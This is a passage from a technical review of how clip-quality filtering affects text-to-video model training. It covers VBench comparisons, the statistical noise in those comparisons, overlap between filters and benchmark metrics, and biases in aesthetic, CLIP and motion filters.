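| Learned filter, with scores as input | 36 million | 78.46 | 59.15 | 74.60 |

Filtering with several hand-set cut-offs, the usual method, lowered the total VBench score by 0.67 points compared with training on the unfiltered pool. Filtering with a single score per clip, predicted by a network trained on experts' ratings, raised it by 0.16. Wang and colleagues conclude that filtering is necessary, but the 0.16-point gain depends on how VBench weights its two parts. The quality score rose by 0.61 points, while the semantic score fell by 1.64. If the two counted equally, the model trained on the unfiltered pool would score higher, at 62.1 against 61.6.

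On the evidence of the last two rows, giving the model scores for clip quality works much better than removing poor clips. In those runs, the model received each clip's motion, aesthetic and clarity scores as extra input during training, much as Ge and colleagues put motion scores in captions. A user could then ask for high scores when generating a video. Adding the scores raised the total by about 3 points with either pool, and filtering then added only 0.27 points more.

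Another team, testing a text-to-video model, used motion and aesthetic scores to filter 30 million clips from the public dataset Panda-70M down to 10 million. The model's VBench quality score rose from 80.4 to 80.8 and its semantic score fell from 73.6 to 73.4, a gain of about 0.3 in the weighted total. The Fréchet video distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated videos are from those of real ones, improved from 770.9 to 759.2. An earlier change to the captioning method in the same project had improved the distance about three times as much, from 808.1 to 770.9.

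In the most carefully controlled recent test, training on a larger pool that included rejected clips worked better than training on selected clips alone. *VidaForge* compares the selected half of its collection with a mixture of selected and rejected clips. The researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Wan 2.1 from scratch for about 6,000 steps, using either one pass through 580,000 mixed clips or two passes through 290,000 selected clips. The mixed pool scored 60.64 on VBench and the selected pool 59.74. The researchers repeated the comparison three times, and the mixed pool scored higher every time, by 0.53 to 1.15 points.

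Several differences could explain why Blattmann and colleagues got the opposite result. Their models started from a trained image generator that could already depict most things, so they may have needed less variety in the video data. Their raw collection also contained many nearly static clips, so filtering could improve it more. Human voters may also notice flaws that VBench doesn't measure.

The length of training also matters. After 6,000 steps, the *VidaForge* models couldn't yet reliably generate coherent videos, and their semantic scores were only about 16 out of 100. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which describes a model for understanding video rather than generating it, reports that training with and without uncurated clips gave similar results for the first 180,000 steps, after which the model trained with uncurated clips stopped improving. The damage from poor clips may therefore appear late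 in training. But a small filtered pool would repeat many more times in a long run, so longer training doesn't necessarily favour filtering.

### Equal numbers of clips

Blattmann and colleagues also compared 50 million filtered clips with 50 million unfiltered ones, and voters again preferred the model trained on the filtered clips. Since the pools were the same size, the result suggests that the filters pick better clips.

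*VidaForge* gives much weaker support. At 290,000 clips and two passes each, the selected pool scored 59.74 and a random pool 59.48, a difference of 0.26. Repeated runs on the same kind of pool varied by more than that, with standard deviations of 0.55 for the selected pool and 0.67 for the random one. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55^2+0.67^2}{3}}\approx 0.50$$

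so the measured advantage is only about half its own uncertainty. If the true difference were 0.26, researchers would need about 90 runs per pool for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a pool made entirely of clips that the filters had rejected scored 59.42, almost the same as the random one.

The VBench gains of 0.16 from the learned filter and about 0.3 on the Panda-70M clips are both smaller than the differences between repeated *VidaForge* runs. Models trained for longer may vary less, but gains this small from single runs are weak evidence of improvement.

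Developers cannot rely on a model's error on held-out clips to judge the quality of the videos it generates. In the *VidaForge* test, the model trained on selected clips had the lowest error, including on clips that the filters had rejected, but the model trained on the mixed pool generated the videos with the highest VBench scores.

### Whether fine-tuning removes the difference

Filtering pretraining clips can improve a video model even after developers fine-tune it on a small, carefully chosen set before release. Blattmann and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the same 250,000 high-quality clips. One had pretrained on 50 million filtered clips, one on 50 million unfiltered clips, and one only on images. After both 10,000 and 50,000 steps, voters ranked the model with filtered pretraining first, the one with unfiltered pretraining second, and the one with no video pretraining last.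 With the same batch size as before, 50,000 steps amount to about 51 passes over the fine-tuning set. That much training on good clips didn't remove the difference, so developers can't rely on fine-tuning to make up for poor pretraining data.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Golden Data*, filtered the fine-tuning set itself. They scored about 280,000 clips for motion quality and visual quality with VideoAlign, a model that rates videos, then fine-tuned the small Wan 2.1 for 2,000 steps on different parts of the set. VideoAlign also rated the generated videos:

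| Fine-tuning clips | Motion quality | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.199 | 3.324 |
| All clips | 2.139 | 3.254 |
| Clips good on exactly one score | 2.091 | 3.234 |
| Clips good on both scores | 2.192 | 3.338 |
| All clips, each used at suited noise levels | 2.256 | 3.345 |

Fine-tuning on only the clips that scored well on both measures gave better results than fine-tuning on all of them. Compared with the original model, the model trained on filtered clips had slightly better visual quality and slightly worse motion quality, so filtering mostly prevented fine-tuning from making the model worse. The comparison somewhat favours filtering because the same scorer chose the clips and judged the results. Filtering made little difference for CogVideoX-5B, a larger generator in which the team trained only a small set of added parameters. Its motion quality rose from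 2.186 to 2.203, and its visual quality fell from 3.259 to 3.237.

The last row comes from a method that keeps imperfect clips but changes how training uses them. Video models determine layout and movement when the noise is heavy and add detail when it is light. Luo and colleagues therefore used clips with good motion but poor pictures mainly at heavy noise, and sharp but static clips mainly at light noise. They also made clips with low scores for both motion and picture quality less likely to enter training. The resulting model did better on both measures than one conventionally fine-tuned on only the best clips. As in the test with scores as input, poor clips were more useful when training took their flaws into account.

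### Comparing one dataset with another

Blattmann and colleagues report that voters also preferred the model trained on their 2.3 million filtered clips to models trained on two public datasets about four times as large. One was WebVid-10M, whose clips carry watermarks, and the other was a 10-million-clip version of InternVid. These results show that the 2.3 million clips were good, but filtering may not be the reason. InternVid's makers had also filtered their clips, for high aesthetic scores, and the two datasets differed in their sources and captions.

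*Koala-36M* shows how much these other differences can matter. Wang and colleagues started with the same raw videos as Panda-70M, cut them again with a better shot detector and wrote longer captions, averaging about 200 words instead of 13. Before any filtering, these changes raised the VBench total from 64.93 to 71.40. That gain is about 40 times what the learned filter then added, so a comparison between Panda-70M and the finished dataset would mostly measure the effect of the new cuts and captions.

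Comparisons between finished models are even harder to interpret. The 2-billion-parameter *Motif-Video 2B* trained on fewer than 10 million clips and scored 83.76 on VBench, above the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, which used at least ten times as much data. Motif Technologies filtered its clips strictly, but it also changed the network's architecture and the training method, and it credits the result mainly to those changes.

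### Harmful output

None of the scores above measures harmful content. Blattmann and colleagues asked voters about visual quality and prompt-following, and VBench has no measure for nudity, sexual content or violence. The four filters that Blattmann and colleagues calibrated don't target such material either. They remove it only when the clip is also static, unattractive, badly captioned or covered in text.

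Wang and colleagues' learned filter screens for both safety and quality. The experts whose ratings trained it were told to reject violent, gory and other disturbing videos as well as shaky or dull ones. The filter may therefore have made the model safer, but we can't tell from a VBench total whether it did.

A model with a better score could also produce more harmful output. If some sexual or violent clips remain in the training pool, a model that follows prompts more closely may also follow harmful prompts more closely. Researchers could check this by comparing the models' unsafe output rates.

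## Which filter helps most, and do the gains add up?

In a test of 21 scores on a text-to-video model, filtering by aesthetic score, NSFW score or frame-text similarity alone raised the average VBench result by slightly less than 1%. Combining two of these filters produced a larger gain, but adding the third reduced it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the test for *Data-Juicer Sandbox* using Data-Juicer, Alibaba's open-source toolkit for preparing training data. Their results are the most detailed available on single filters, but most of the differences are small enough to be affected by chance.

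### One score at a time

Chen and colleagues started with about 1.2 million captioned clips from three public datasets, InternVid, Panda-70M and MSR-VTT. For each score, they sorted the clips, cut the list into thirds and trained on 40,000 clips from each third. This gave 63 pools, plus one pool of 40,000 random clips for comparison. They had also tried cutting the list into two, four or five parts. More parts give a stronger contrast between the top and the bottom but leave fewer clips in each.

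They trained the text-to-video model EasyAnimate on each pool with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's existing weights and trains a small correction to them:

$$W'=W+BA$$

$W$ is a frozen matrix of weights, and $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the narrow side is 16, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Each run made one pass through its pool, using 16 frames per clip at 256 by 256 pixels, and took about 16 hours on one graphics processor. Chen and colleagues trained each model twice, with different random seeds.

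Each model then generated five videos for each of VBench's 946 prompts. The result is the relative change in the mean of the 16 VBench measures:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar s-\bar s_{\text{rand}}}{\bar s_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here $\bar s$ is the mean for the model trained on the selected pool, and $\bar s_{\text{rand}}$ is the mean for the model trained on random clips. A rise from 60.0 to 60.6 therefore counts as 1%. All 16 measures have equal weight, unlike in the VBench total.

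| Score | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | −0.98 ± 0.08 | +0.13 ± 0.09 | +0.96 ± 0.13 |
| NSFW score | +0.82 ± 0.36 | −0.05 ± 0.07 | −0.57 ± 0.07 |
| Frame-text similarity | −1.45 ± 0.69 | +0.23 ± 0.21 | +0.79 ± 0.15 |
| Text area | +0.44 ± 0.04 | +0.02 ± 0.63 | −0.66 ± 0.23 |
| Motion score | −0.55 ± 0.40 | +0.33 ± 0.21 | +0.32 ± 0.15 |

(Changes are in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.)

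The third of clips with the highest aesthetic scores produced the largest gain. But the gap between the best and worst thirds was widest for frame-text similarity (2.24 points, compared with 1.94 for aesthetics), because clips that matched their captions poorly did more damage than clips with low aesthetic scores.

Developers usually drop the worst clips instead of keeping only the best third. Averaging the results for the two better thirds gives a rough estimate of the gain from dropping the worst third, which is about 0.5% for aesthetics and for frame-text similarity, 0.4% for the NSFW score, 0.3% for motion and 0.2% for text area. This assumes that a mixed pool performs midway between its parts. The table fits that assumption, since the three thirds make up the whole collection and their results average close to zero for every score.

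### How much of this is luck?

The standard deviations in the table probably understate the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues sorted the clips by the number of words in the caption and, separately, by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Both methods should pick out largely the same clips as having the shortest captions. Yet the lowest third by tokens gained 0.53 ± 0.04% and the lowest third by words lost 0.49 ± 0.07%, a gap more than ten times the stated deviations. Two runs can agree by chance, and they may not show how much the results would change with a different 40,000 clips.

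The captions also allow a rough estimate of the real noise. Twelve of the 21 scores depend only on the caption's text, and results for the 36 pools selected with those scores have a standard deviation of 0.33 points. Some of that variation may come from caption style, so the noise could be smaller.

None of those 36 pools gained more than 0.54%, so the three leading filters stand out with gains of 0.79% to 0.96%. The gaps between the three are smaller than the noise, so they can't be reliably ranked. The gains for text area and motion are no larger than those from sorting captions by length or by their share of special characters. The leading results are also likely to be somewhat inflated, because the best of 63 results is usually partly due to luck.

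### Combining filters

Chen and colleagues next combined the three leading filters, selecting clips that ranked in the best third on each score used. The best pair was a low NSFW score and a high frame-text similarity, which together raised the mean by 2.48%, more than the 1.61% sum of their separate gains. Adding the best single filter, a high aesthetic score, reduced the gain to 1.88%, below the 2.57% sum of all three separate gains.

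A gain of 2.48% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop from there to 1.88% could be. If each pool's result varies by 0.33 points, the difference between two pools varies by about 0.47 points, and a gap of 0.60 points or more would arise by chance about one time in five. The surplus over 1.61% is similarly uncertain.

If the drop is real, the cause may be a lack of variety rather than a shortage of clips, since every training pool held 40,000. Chen and colleagues found that the video scores were largely unrelated, so two filters should leave about a ninth of the collection and three about a twenty-seventh. Two filters did leave 147,000 clips, or 12%. Adding the aesthetic filter would leave only about 45,000, so the training pool would have contained nearly all of them.

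The pool from the winning pair included clips that many developers would have rejected. The dataset page, *data juicer t2v optimal data pool* from Data-Juicer, shows an example about pumpkins and bubble wands. Its frame-text similarity is high, at 0.354, but its aesthetic score is equivalent to about 4.6 out of 10, below the *Open-Sora Plan* cut-off of 4.75. The watermark detector gave it a 53% probability of having a watermark.

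Chen and colleagues also tried combining filters with complementary strengths. They sorted the VBench measures into three groups that rose and fell together across their models: consistency in still scenes, movement, and picture quality together with prompt match. The best filters for these groups were motion, clip length and aesthetics, respectively. Every combination of the three lowered the model's performance. Two of them had helped little on their own, with gains of only 0.04 ± 0.84% from the best third for clip length and 0.33% from the best third for motion. Chen and colleagues found that filters that did well alone tended to do well in combinations, so the choice of filters may explain this failure as much as the stacking does.

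Researchers have tested few filter combinations. Splitting each of 21 scores into thirds gives 1,890 possible pairs and 35,910 possible triples. Testing every pair twice would take about 60,000 GPU-hours, or ten months on eight GPUs.

Two filters complemented each other in training a video-editing model. *InsViE-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset for editing videos by written instruction, reports that dropping either filter made the model worse in every respect. Removing the filter that used GPT-4o, a model that processes text and images, made the edited videos match the text much less well, while removing the optical-flow filter reduced consistency over time the most. Each filter may have caught different errors in the training clips, such as edits that ignored the instruction. A clip of average beauty doesn't contain an error of this kind, so discarding it may reduce variety more than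 it improves quality.

### Repeating good clips or adding worse ones

Strict filters leave fewer clips, so a developer with computing time to spare must either repeat the good ones or admit worse ones. Chen and colleagues compared the two choices with equal amounts of computation. They trained for up to ten passes on 40,000 clips from the winning pair's pool, and separately for single passes on less strictly selected pools of 80,000 to 400,000 clips. Repeating the better clips gave better results, and the improvement was still nearly linear at ten passes, the most they tried.

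*VidaForge* reports the opposite result, with one pass through a mixed pool beating two passes through selected clips. The starting point may again explain the difference, because EasyAnimate could already generate video, whereas the *VidaForge* models started from scratch. LoRA also trains few parameters, which leaves less room to memorise repeated clips. Ten passes through 40,000 clips come to 400,000 training examples, a twenty-fifth of the number in each of Blattmann and colleagues' test runs. The EasyAnimate result therefore supports repeating good clips in light fine-tuning, but doesn't show that repetition helps in pretraining.

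### Transfer to a larger test

Chen and colleagues argue that small, cheap experiments can guide larger ones, and they support this with Hoeffding's inequality:

$$P\big(\Delta_{\text{pool}}-\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{full}}]\ge\epsilon\big)\le e^{-2\epsilon^2/(b-a)^2}$$

$\Delta_{\text{pool}}$ is the gain measured on a small pool, which always lies between $a$ and $b$, and $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{full}}]$ is the expected gain on the full data. The left side is the probability that the small test overstates the gain by at least $\epsilon$. This guarantee is weak for effects of this size. If the measured gain always fell within a band 1 point wide, the chance of overstating it by at least half a point could be as high as $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. The derivation also assumes that a helpful filter helps at least as much at full scale, which the small experiments are partly meant to establish.

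The practical test used T2V-Turbo, a text-to-video model with a different architecture. Its developers trained it with LoRA to imitate an older model, VideoCrafter-2.0, and to earn high marks from two reward models, one for single frames and one for whole videos. Chen and colleagues replaced its training clips with the 147,000 from the winning pair and then made further changes, each on top of the last:

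| Version | Quality | Semantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T2V-Turbo | 82.57 | 74.76 | 81.01 |
| New training clips | 83.40 | 75.60 | 81.84 |
| LoRA starts from T2V-Turbo's weights | 83.47 | 75.19 | 81.82 |
| T2V-Turbo replaces VideoCrafter-2.0 as teacher | 79.48 | 77.92 | 79.16 |
| Penalty for departing from real clips | 83.14 | 77.93 | 82.10 |
| Further training on 228,000 more clips | 83.38 | 79.13 | 82.53 |

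The new clips account for 0.83 points of the 1.52-point rise, but even this step doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The original model had trained on WebVid's watermarked clips, and Chen and colleagues set the new training to six passes. Training on 147,000 random clips from their own collection would have separated the effect of the filters from that of the new source, but they didn't do this.

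In the last step, Chen and colleagues restored the aesthetic filter and added a motion filter to select the 228,000 extra clips, although their small experiments had favoured leaving the aesthetic filter out. They also changed the teacher again and cut the weight of the reward models by 80%. The final gain of 0.43 points could come from any of these changes.

In September 2024, a total score of 82.53 ranked first on VBench's public leaderboard, just ahead of the commercial model Gen-3 at 82.32. By July 2026, 27 entries evaluated by VBench's own team had higher totals, led by the openly released IPOW at 88.26. The leaderboard's standard view omits many of the newest systems, including Veo 3.1, Seedance 2.0 and Gemini Omni Flash, which *Sci-VBench* (2026) covers in its benchmark of scientific scenes.

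The leaderboard also shows that a VBench total can change without new training. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 scores 82.61 with VBench's original prompts and 84.23 when a language model first rewrites them. That 1.62-point difference is slightly larger than the combined gain Chen and colleagues got from new clips and new training methods.

### Filters and benchmark share their scorers

VBench computes its 16 measures with existing models, some of which are the same as, or closely related to, those that developers use to filter clips. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *VBench*, give the method for each measure:

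| VBench measures | Method | Related filter |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality | LAION's aesthetic predictor, averaged over frames | aesthetic score |
| Dynamic degree | optical flow from RAFT | motion score |
| Background consistency, appearance style | CLIP | frame-text similarity |
| Temporal style, overall consistency | ViCLIP, a video version of CLIP | frame-text similarity |
| Subject consistency | similarity of frames according to DINO, an image model | none |
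| Temporal flickering | pixel changes between frames of still scenes | none |
| Motion smoothness | comparison with frames that another model interpolates | none |
| Imaging quality | MUSIQ, a model that detects noise, blur and overexposure | blur tests |
| Object class, multiple objects, colour, spatial relationship | GRiT, an object detector | none |
| Human action | UMT, an action classifier | none |
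| Scene | Tag2Text, a captioning model | none |

This makes some of the evidence circular. Suppose a predictor overrates sunsets. The filter keeps more sunset clips, the model learns to generate more sunsets, and a similar predictor in the benchmark then gives the model a higher score. The higher score shows that the model has learned from its clips, but not that people would like its videos better. The votes that Blattmann and colleagues collected don't have this problem.

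The filters in Chen and colleagues' test overlap closely with VBench's metrics. Data-Juicer's default aesthetic scorer is a CLIP-based predictor of the same family as VBench's, according to the toolkit's documentation page *data_juicer.ops.filter.image_aesthetics_filter module*. For motion, where the toolkit offers a choice, *Data-Juicer 2.0* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of some filters that use simple image processing and others that use RAFT, the network behind VBench's dynamic degree.

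The shared aesthetic predictor can hardly explain the whole gain from the aesthetic filter, though. LaVie, one of four text-to-video models that Huang and colleagues tested, has a mean of 63.8 over the 16 measures, so a gain of 0.96% would raise its mean by 0.61 points. If the other 15 measures stayed the same, aesthetic quality would have to rise by nearly 10 points. A rise that large from one pass through 40,000 clips is unlikely, given that LaVie scored only about 3 points higher on aesthetic quality than ModelScope, another of the four.

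Huang and colleagues suggest using VBench's measures to clean training data. That would make the problem worse, because developers would be selecting clips with the same measures used to grade the result. They also observe that generated videos of food almost always had the highest aesthetic scores of eight subject categories, although food made up only 11% of WebVid-10M. Food also scored highest among the real clips, which they take as a sign that the quality of clips may matter more than their quantity. But the same predictor rated both sets, so it may just favour pictures of food.

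### A benchmark at odds with itself on motion

VBench rewards movement with one measure and tends to penalise it with several others. Subject consistency, for example, is

$$S=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{\langle d_1,d_t\rangle+\langle d_{t-1},d_t\rangle}{2}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames, $d_t$ is the embedding of frame $t$, scaled to length 1, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is cosine similarity. A video that doesn't move at all has identical frames and scores a perfect 1. The dynamic degree is there to counter this. VBench averages the largest 5% of the optical-flow values in each video to decide whether it is static, and the score is the share of videos that aren't.

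In Huang and colleagues' comparison, 90% of VideoCrafter's videos contained motion, against 50% of LaVie's, but VideoCrafter scored worse on subject consistency, background consistency, flickering and smoothness. Among Chen and colleagues' own models, the motion score (dynamic degree) also tended to fall as many of the other measures rose.

The motion filter's gain of about 0.3% is therefore hard to interpret. The filter may have had little effect, or it may have raised the dynamic degree considerably and lowered several other scores by almost as much in total. Telling these apart requires the score on each of the 16 measures, not just their mean.

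The dynamic degree can also dominate a comparison because each video counts as either moving or static. VBench has around 100 prompts for each measure and five videos per prompt. If another 50 or so of those 500 videos moved just enough to count as dynamic, the score would rise by 10 points, about enough to raise the mean by 1%. Between the two leaderboard entries for Open-Sora 2.0, both from March 2025, the dynamic degree rose from 21% to 71% and the total rose from 81.71 to 84.34, while most other measures stayed the same to the second decimal.

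Huang and colleagues checked VBench against people's judgements and found strong agreement on every measure. The four models they compared differed widely, with aesthetic quality scores ranging from 38% to 55%. The check shows that VBench can rank such models, but not that people would notice a 1% difference between two versions of EasyAnimate.

### The NSFW score is not a test of removing nudity

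None of VBench's measures corresponds to the NSFW filter, so the filter's gain of 0.82% is less likely to be circular. But the gain doesn't show that removing sexual content improves a video model. Data-Juicer's published recipe keeps clips whose NSFW score, averaged over three frames, is at most 0.000195 on a scale from 0 to 1. A filter meant to remove nudity might use a cut-off of 0.5, about 2,500 times higher. The published cut-off is probably the boundary of the lowest-scoring third. If so, two thirds of the collection scored above it, and almost all of those clips must be harmless.

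If the classifier works at all, the explicit clips are in the highest third, and the other two contain practically none. Yet the lowest third did 0.87 points better than the middle third, a difference that removing nudity can't explain.

The score may instead reflect some other property of the clips. For example, clips with people may get slightly higher NSFW scores because the classifier reacts to skin. Huang and colleagues found that video models did especially badly on people, even though people were the largest category in WebVid-10M, at 26% of the clips. A pool with fewer people might then be easier to learn from. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but counting how many clips in each third contain people would be a simple start.

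Chen and colleagues' results for other kinds of model also suggest the NSFW score measures more than indecency. For a model that describes images in words, the third of the data with the *highest* NSFW scores gave the best result of all, a gain of 66 ± 33%. They attribute this to variety, because unusual pictures tend to get higher scores.

The experiment also didn't measure harmful output, which VBench doesn't cover. A later extension, *VBench++* (2024), adds tests of trustworthiness, but these aren't among the 16 measures that Chen and colleagues averaged.

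## What do the quality filters wrongly favour or discard?

The aesthetic, caption-match and motion scores also reflect properties that developers did not intend them to measure. The most common aesthetic predictor ranks realistic paintings and landscapes above abstract art and pictures of objects. CLIP filtering drops web images of older women, and captions that mention gay or transgender people, more often than comparable material. Motion filters do not reliably distinguish a filmed scene from a photograph that slides across the screen. The audits of excluded people and content cover still images, so the size of these errors in video datasets is uncertain. For video models, the best-supported remedy is to keep imperfect clips and give the model their scores during training.

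### Paintings, landscapes and strong contrast

In *Swap Attention in Spatiotemporal Diffusions for Text-to-Video Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran LAION's aesthetic predictor on HD-VG-130M, their collection of 130 million YouTube clips. Most clips scored around 4.7, and art films typically scored about 6. Above 6.5, many clips showed only a still painting, and most of the others showed people painting. The team concluded that the predictor scores paintings higher than realistic scenes.

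How much this bias affects the training data depends on the cut-off. The HD-VG filter removed only clips that scored below 4, or 9% of the collection. These were usually ordinary people's uploads, with clear content but haphazard framing and low contrast, so even a lenient cut-off makes everyday footage rarer. The bias towards paintings matters more when developers keep only the highest-scoring clips, as many do for fine-tuning. Requiring a minimum amount of motion then removes clips of still paintings, but not clips of people painting.

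Lin and colleagues report that the LAION-trained predictor strongly favours high colour contrast, which was one reason they replaced it for their final selection. They give no measurements, but the low contrast of HD-VG's low-scoring clips is consistent with their report. A well-filmed street on an overcast day could therefore score lower than a mediocre sunset. The predictor also scores single frames, so its scores can't reflect whether movement is graceful or jerky.

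### An audit of the aesthetic predictor

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, tested the same predictor on about 330,000 images of art, from New York's Metropolitan Museum and the online encyclopedia WikiArt. A selection of their results:

| Images | Median score | Scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| WikiArt, cityscapes | 5.97 | 539 of 4,602 |
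| WikiArt, portraits | 5.90 | 693 of 14,112 |
| WikiArt, nudes | 5.45 | 3 of 1,923 |
| WikiArt, abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0 of 4,968 |
| Museum, European paintings | 5.73 | 35 of 2,289 |
| Museum, Asian art | 4.93 | 60 of 30,597 |
| Museum, European sculpture and decorative arts | 4.72 | 1 of 37,709 |
| Museum, Africa, ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 of 6,191 |
| Museum, Islamic art | 4.56 | 0 of 13,054 |

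The WikiArt results qualify the HD-VG finding, because the predictor doesn't favour all paintings. Landscapes, cityscapes and portraits make up 39% of WikiArt but 73% of its images scoring above 6.5. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, 208 reached that score, compared with only one of 762 by Picasso.

Video pipelines commonly use lower cut-offs, such as the 4.75 in *Open-Sora Plan*. At that cut-off, at least half the images would fail in eight of the museum's 19 departments, including those for Islamic, Egyptian, medieval and African art. Taylor and colleagues describe the pattern as a preference for Western and Japanese art, but they acknowledge that the kind of object explains part of it. European sculpture and decorative arts score almost the same as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and both departments are full of photographs of objects.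 The predictor's low scores for such photographs may therefore account for much of the gap between European paintings and African carvings.

Painted nudes were far rarer than portraits among the top scores, so an aesthetic filter doesn't seem to concentrate them there. But their median score was 5.45, so at least half would pass even a cut-off of 5.

Taylor and colleagues also studied who appears in the images the predictor likes. They took LAION-Aesthetics, about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5, and compared its captions with those of the roughly 625,000 images that scored 6.5 or more. For each term they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

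$$\mathrm{PMI}(w)=\log\frac{P(w\mid S)}{P(w)}$$

The value for a term $w$ is $\log\frac{P(w\mid S)}{P(w)}$, where $P(w)$ is the share of all captions that contain the term and $P(w\mid S)$ is its share among the captions of high-scoring images $S$. It is zero if the predictor neither favours nor disfavours the term. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of all the identity terms and appeared in 15,706 high-scoring captions. Terms for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also more common in high-scoring captions than in captions overall, while terms for men, Jews, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people were rarer. "Latino" and its variants had a value of −0.95, so they appeared 39% as often as expected if the logarithm is natural, or 52% as often if it has base 2.

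Some of the counts are very small, with "gay" appearing 102 times in the high-scoring captions, "transgender" 9 times and "non-binary" not at all. The comparison also leaves out every image scoring below 4.5, where many video pipelines set their cut-off. It therefore shows who becomes more common near the top of the ranking, but can't show who is removed at that cut-off.

The predictor's training data probably explains which images it favours. About 60% of the 428,632 images came from an English-language photography contest site, where members voted on them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were pictures that AI enthusiasts generated with an early version of Stable Diffusion and rated themselves, with 50 people supplying 87% of the ratings. The remaining 6% were images with logos, which 18 volunteers rated. LAION's founder chose the network's design and the mix of data largely by looking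 at the results and following his own taste.

Training the predictor on those votes also discarded some of their meaning. Contest members judged how well a photograph suited a theme, and pictures for themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. The predictor treats these marks as absolute, so it may undervalue frightening or gloomy scenes even when they are well shot. It also learned only the average mark. A picture that half the voters give 2 and half give 9 averages 5.5, the same as one that everybody finds mediocre, and the contest's most divisive pictures tended to be unconventional.

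### Who drops out when CLIP checks the caption

CLIP's average similarity ignores the order of the frames, and individual frames may not show which action is happening. A picture of a half-open door fits "she opens the door" and "she closes the door" equally well, so the filter can keep a clip whose caption describes the wrong action. The original CLIP also accepts at most 77 tokens of text. Captions in *Koala-36M* average 200 words, so CLIP would process only about the first third of a caption that long, and mistakes after that point wouldn't affect the score.

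CLIP filtering also keeps images of some groups of people more often than others. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited the filter on 12.8 million web images from DataComp, a benchmark for choosing image-text training data. Like the benchmark's developers, they kept the 30% of images that CLIP scored as best matching their text, then compared how often images of different groups passed. They inferred which groups an image showed from words in the caption or with face-analysis software, because the dataset doesn't record this.

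Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity terms. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, the share that software classified as women fell from 41% before filtering to 38% afterwards. The drop was mainly among older women. Among children and teenagers, images of boys passed less often than images of girls. The filter tended to remove more of the groups that were already scarce, which Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification".

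Language and source made a larger difference. English text passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% for the whole collection, and sites from non-Western countries generally had lower pass rates than Western ones. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any category. Some word pairings also followed stereotypes; for example, captions with "career" or "technology" passed more often when they mentioned men than when they mentioned women.

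These gaps may come from the web text rather than from bias in CLIP itself against a group, because some sites describe their pictures more carefully than others. Video developers usually replace such text with machine-written English captions, which should remove the language gap and perhaps some of the others. The new captions could also introduce gaps if the captioning model describes some people less accurately. Any remaining bias would matter most under a strict cut-off, such as the one Blattmann and colleagues chose for caption match.

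### Movement that isn't there, and calm that is useful

Motion scores depend on the cut detector that runs before them. Wang and colleagues, who made the *Koala-36M* dataset, tested detectors on 10,000 clips, about half of which contained a transition between shots. Two versions of the widely used program PySceneDetect found 31% and 41% of the transitions, and about four in ten of the cuts they reported were false. Missed cuts inflate the motion score. Fast movement often triggers false cuts, which split action scenes into pieces that may be too short to keep.

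*Koala-36M* replaced the program with a classifier that compares the colours and edges of neighbouring frames and reports a cut only when a change stands out from the changes just before it. The classifier found 94% of the transitions, but a quarter of the cuts it reported were still false.

Photographs that slide or zoom are harder to catch, because every point really does move on the screen. For HD-VG, Wang, Yang and colleagues used the fact that such movement is unusually uniform. They calculated the average length of the optical flow, $O_{avg}$, and its mean deviation, $O_{md}$, and kept a clip only if

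$$\frac{O_{avg}}{O_{md}}<2\quad\text{or}\quad O_{md}>6$$

If every measured movement is 10 pixels, the deviation is 0 and the clip fails. If the camera passes a nearby object, so that half the movements are 30 pixels and half are 5, the average is 17.5, the deviation is 12.5 and the ratio of average to deviation is 1.4, so the clip passes. The rule removed nearly 10% of the collection, probably including some real footage, because a slow pan across distant mountains moves almost everything by the same amount.

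Minimum motion thresholds discard calm scenes by design. HD-VG's threshold, an average flow of 0.2 pixels, removed under 4% of clips, and the shape of the distribution suggested that most of these were stills. The experts who rated clips for *Koala-36M* applied a stricter rule, marking down any clip in which movement covered less than 30% of the frame, which could easily include a person talking or a candle burning. A model can still learn from such clips what things look like, which may be one reason Blattmann and colleagues' model followed prompts best when they left out the motion filter.

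Sharpness and aesthetic filters, by contrast, may leave a pool with less motion. In the 48 million clips that Wang and colleagues started with, motion had a correlation of −0.40 with clarity and −0.25 with aesthetic score. This direct measurement is better evidence than the positive link that Lin and colleagues' rounded clip counts suggested. If clarity and motion follow bell curves, a filter that drops the least clear quarter of clips would remove about 43% of the fastest-moving quarter but only 10% of the slowest quarter.

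Text filters can also remove too much, because shop signs, packaging and printed shirts are part of ordinary scenes. The HD-VG team wanted to remove only channel names and subtitles, so it checked for text just near the edges of the frame. This still removed 37% of the clips, but 73% of the remaining clips contained text elsewhere in the frame.

### Training a better judge

One remedy is to train a new aesthetic model on more careful comparisons. HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues (2025) did this for their video generator, *LTX-Video*. They had people choose the better-looking picture in tens of thousands of pairs, in which both pictures shared at least one of their three main content labels. A person might compare two plates of food, but rarely a plate of food and a car park. They then trained the model to give the preferred picture the higher score. They aimed to keep the filter from changing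 the mix of subjects in the pool.

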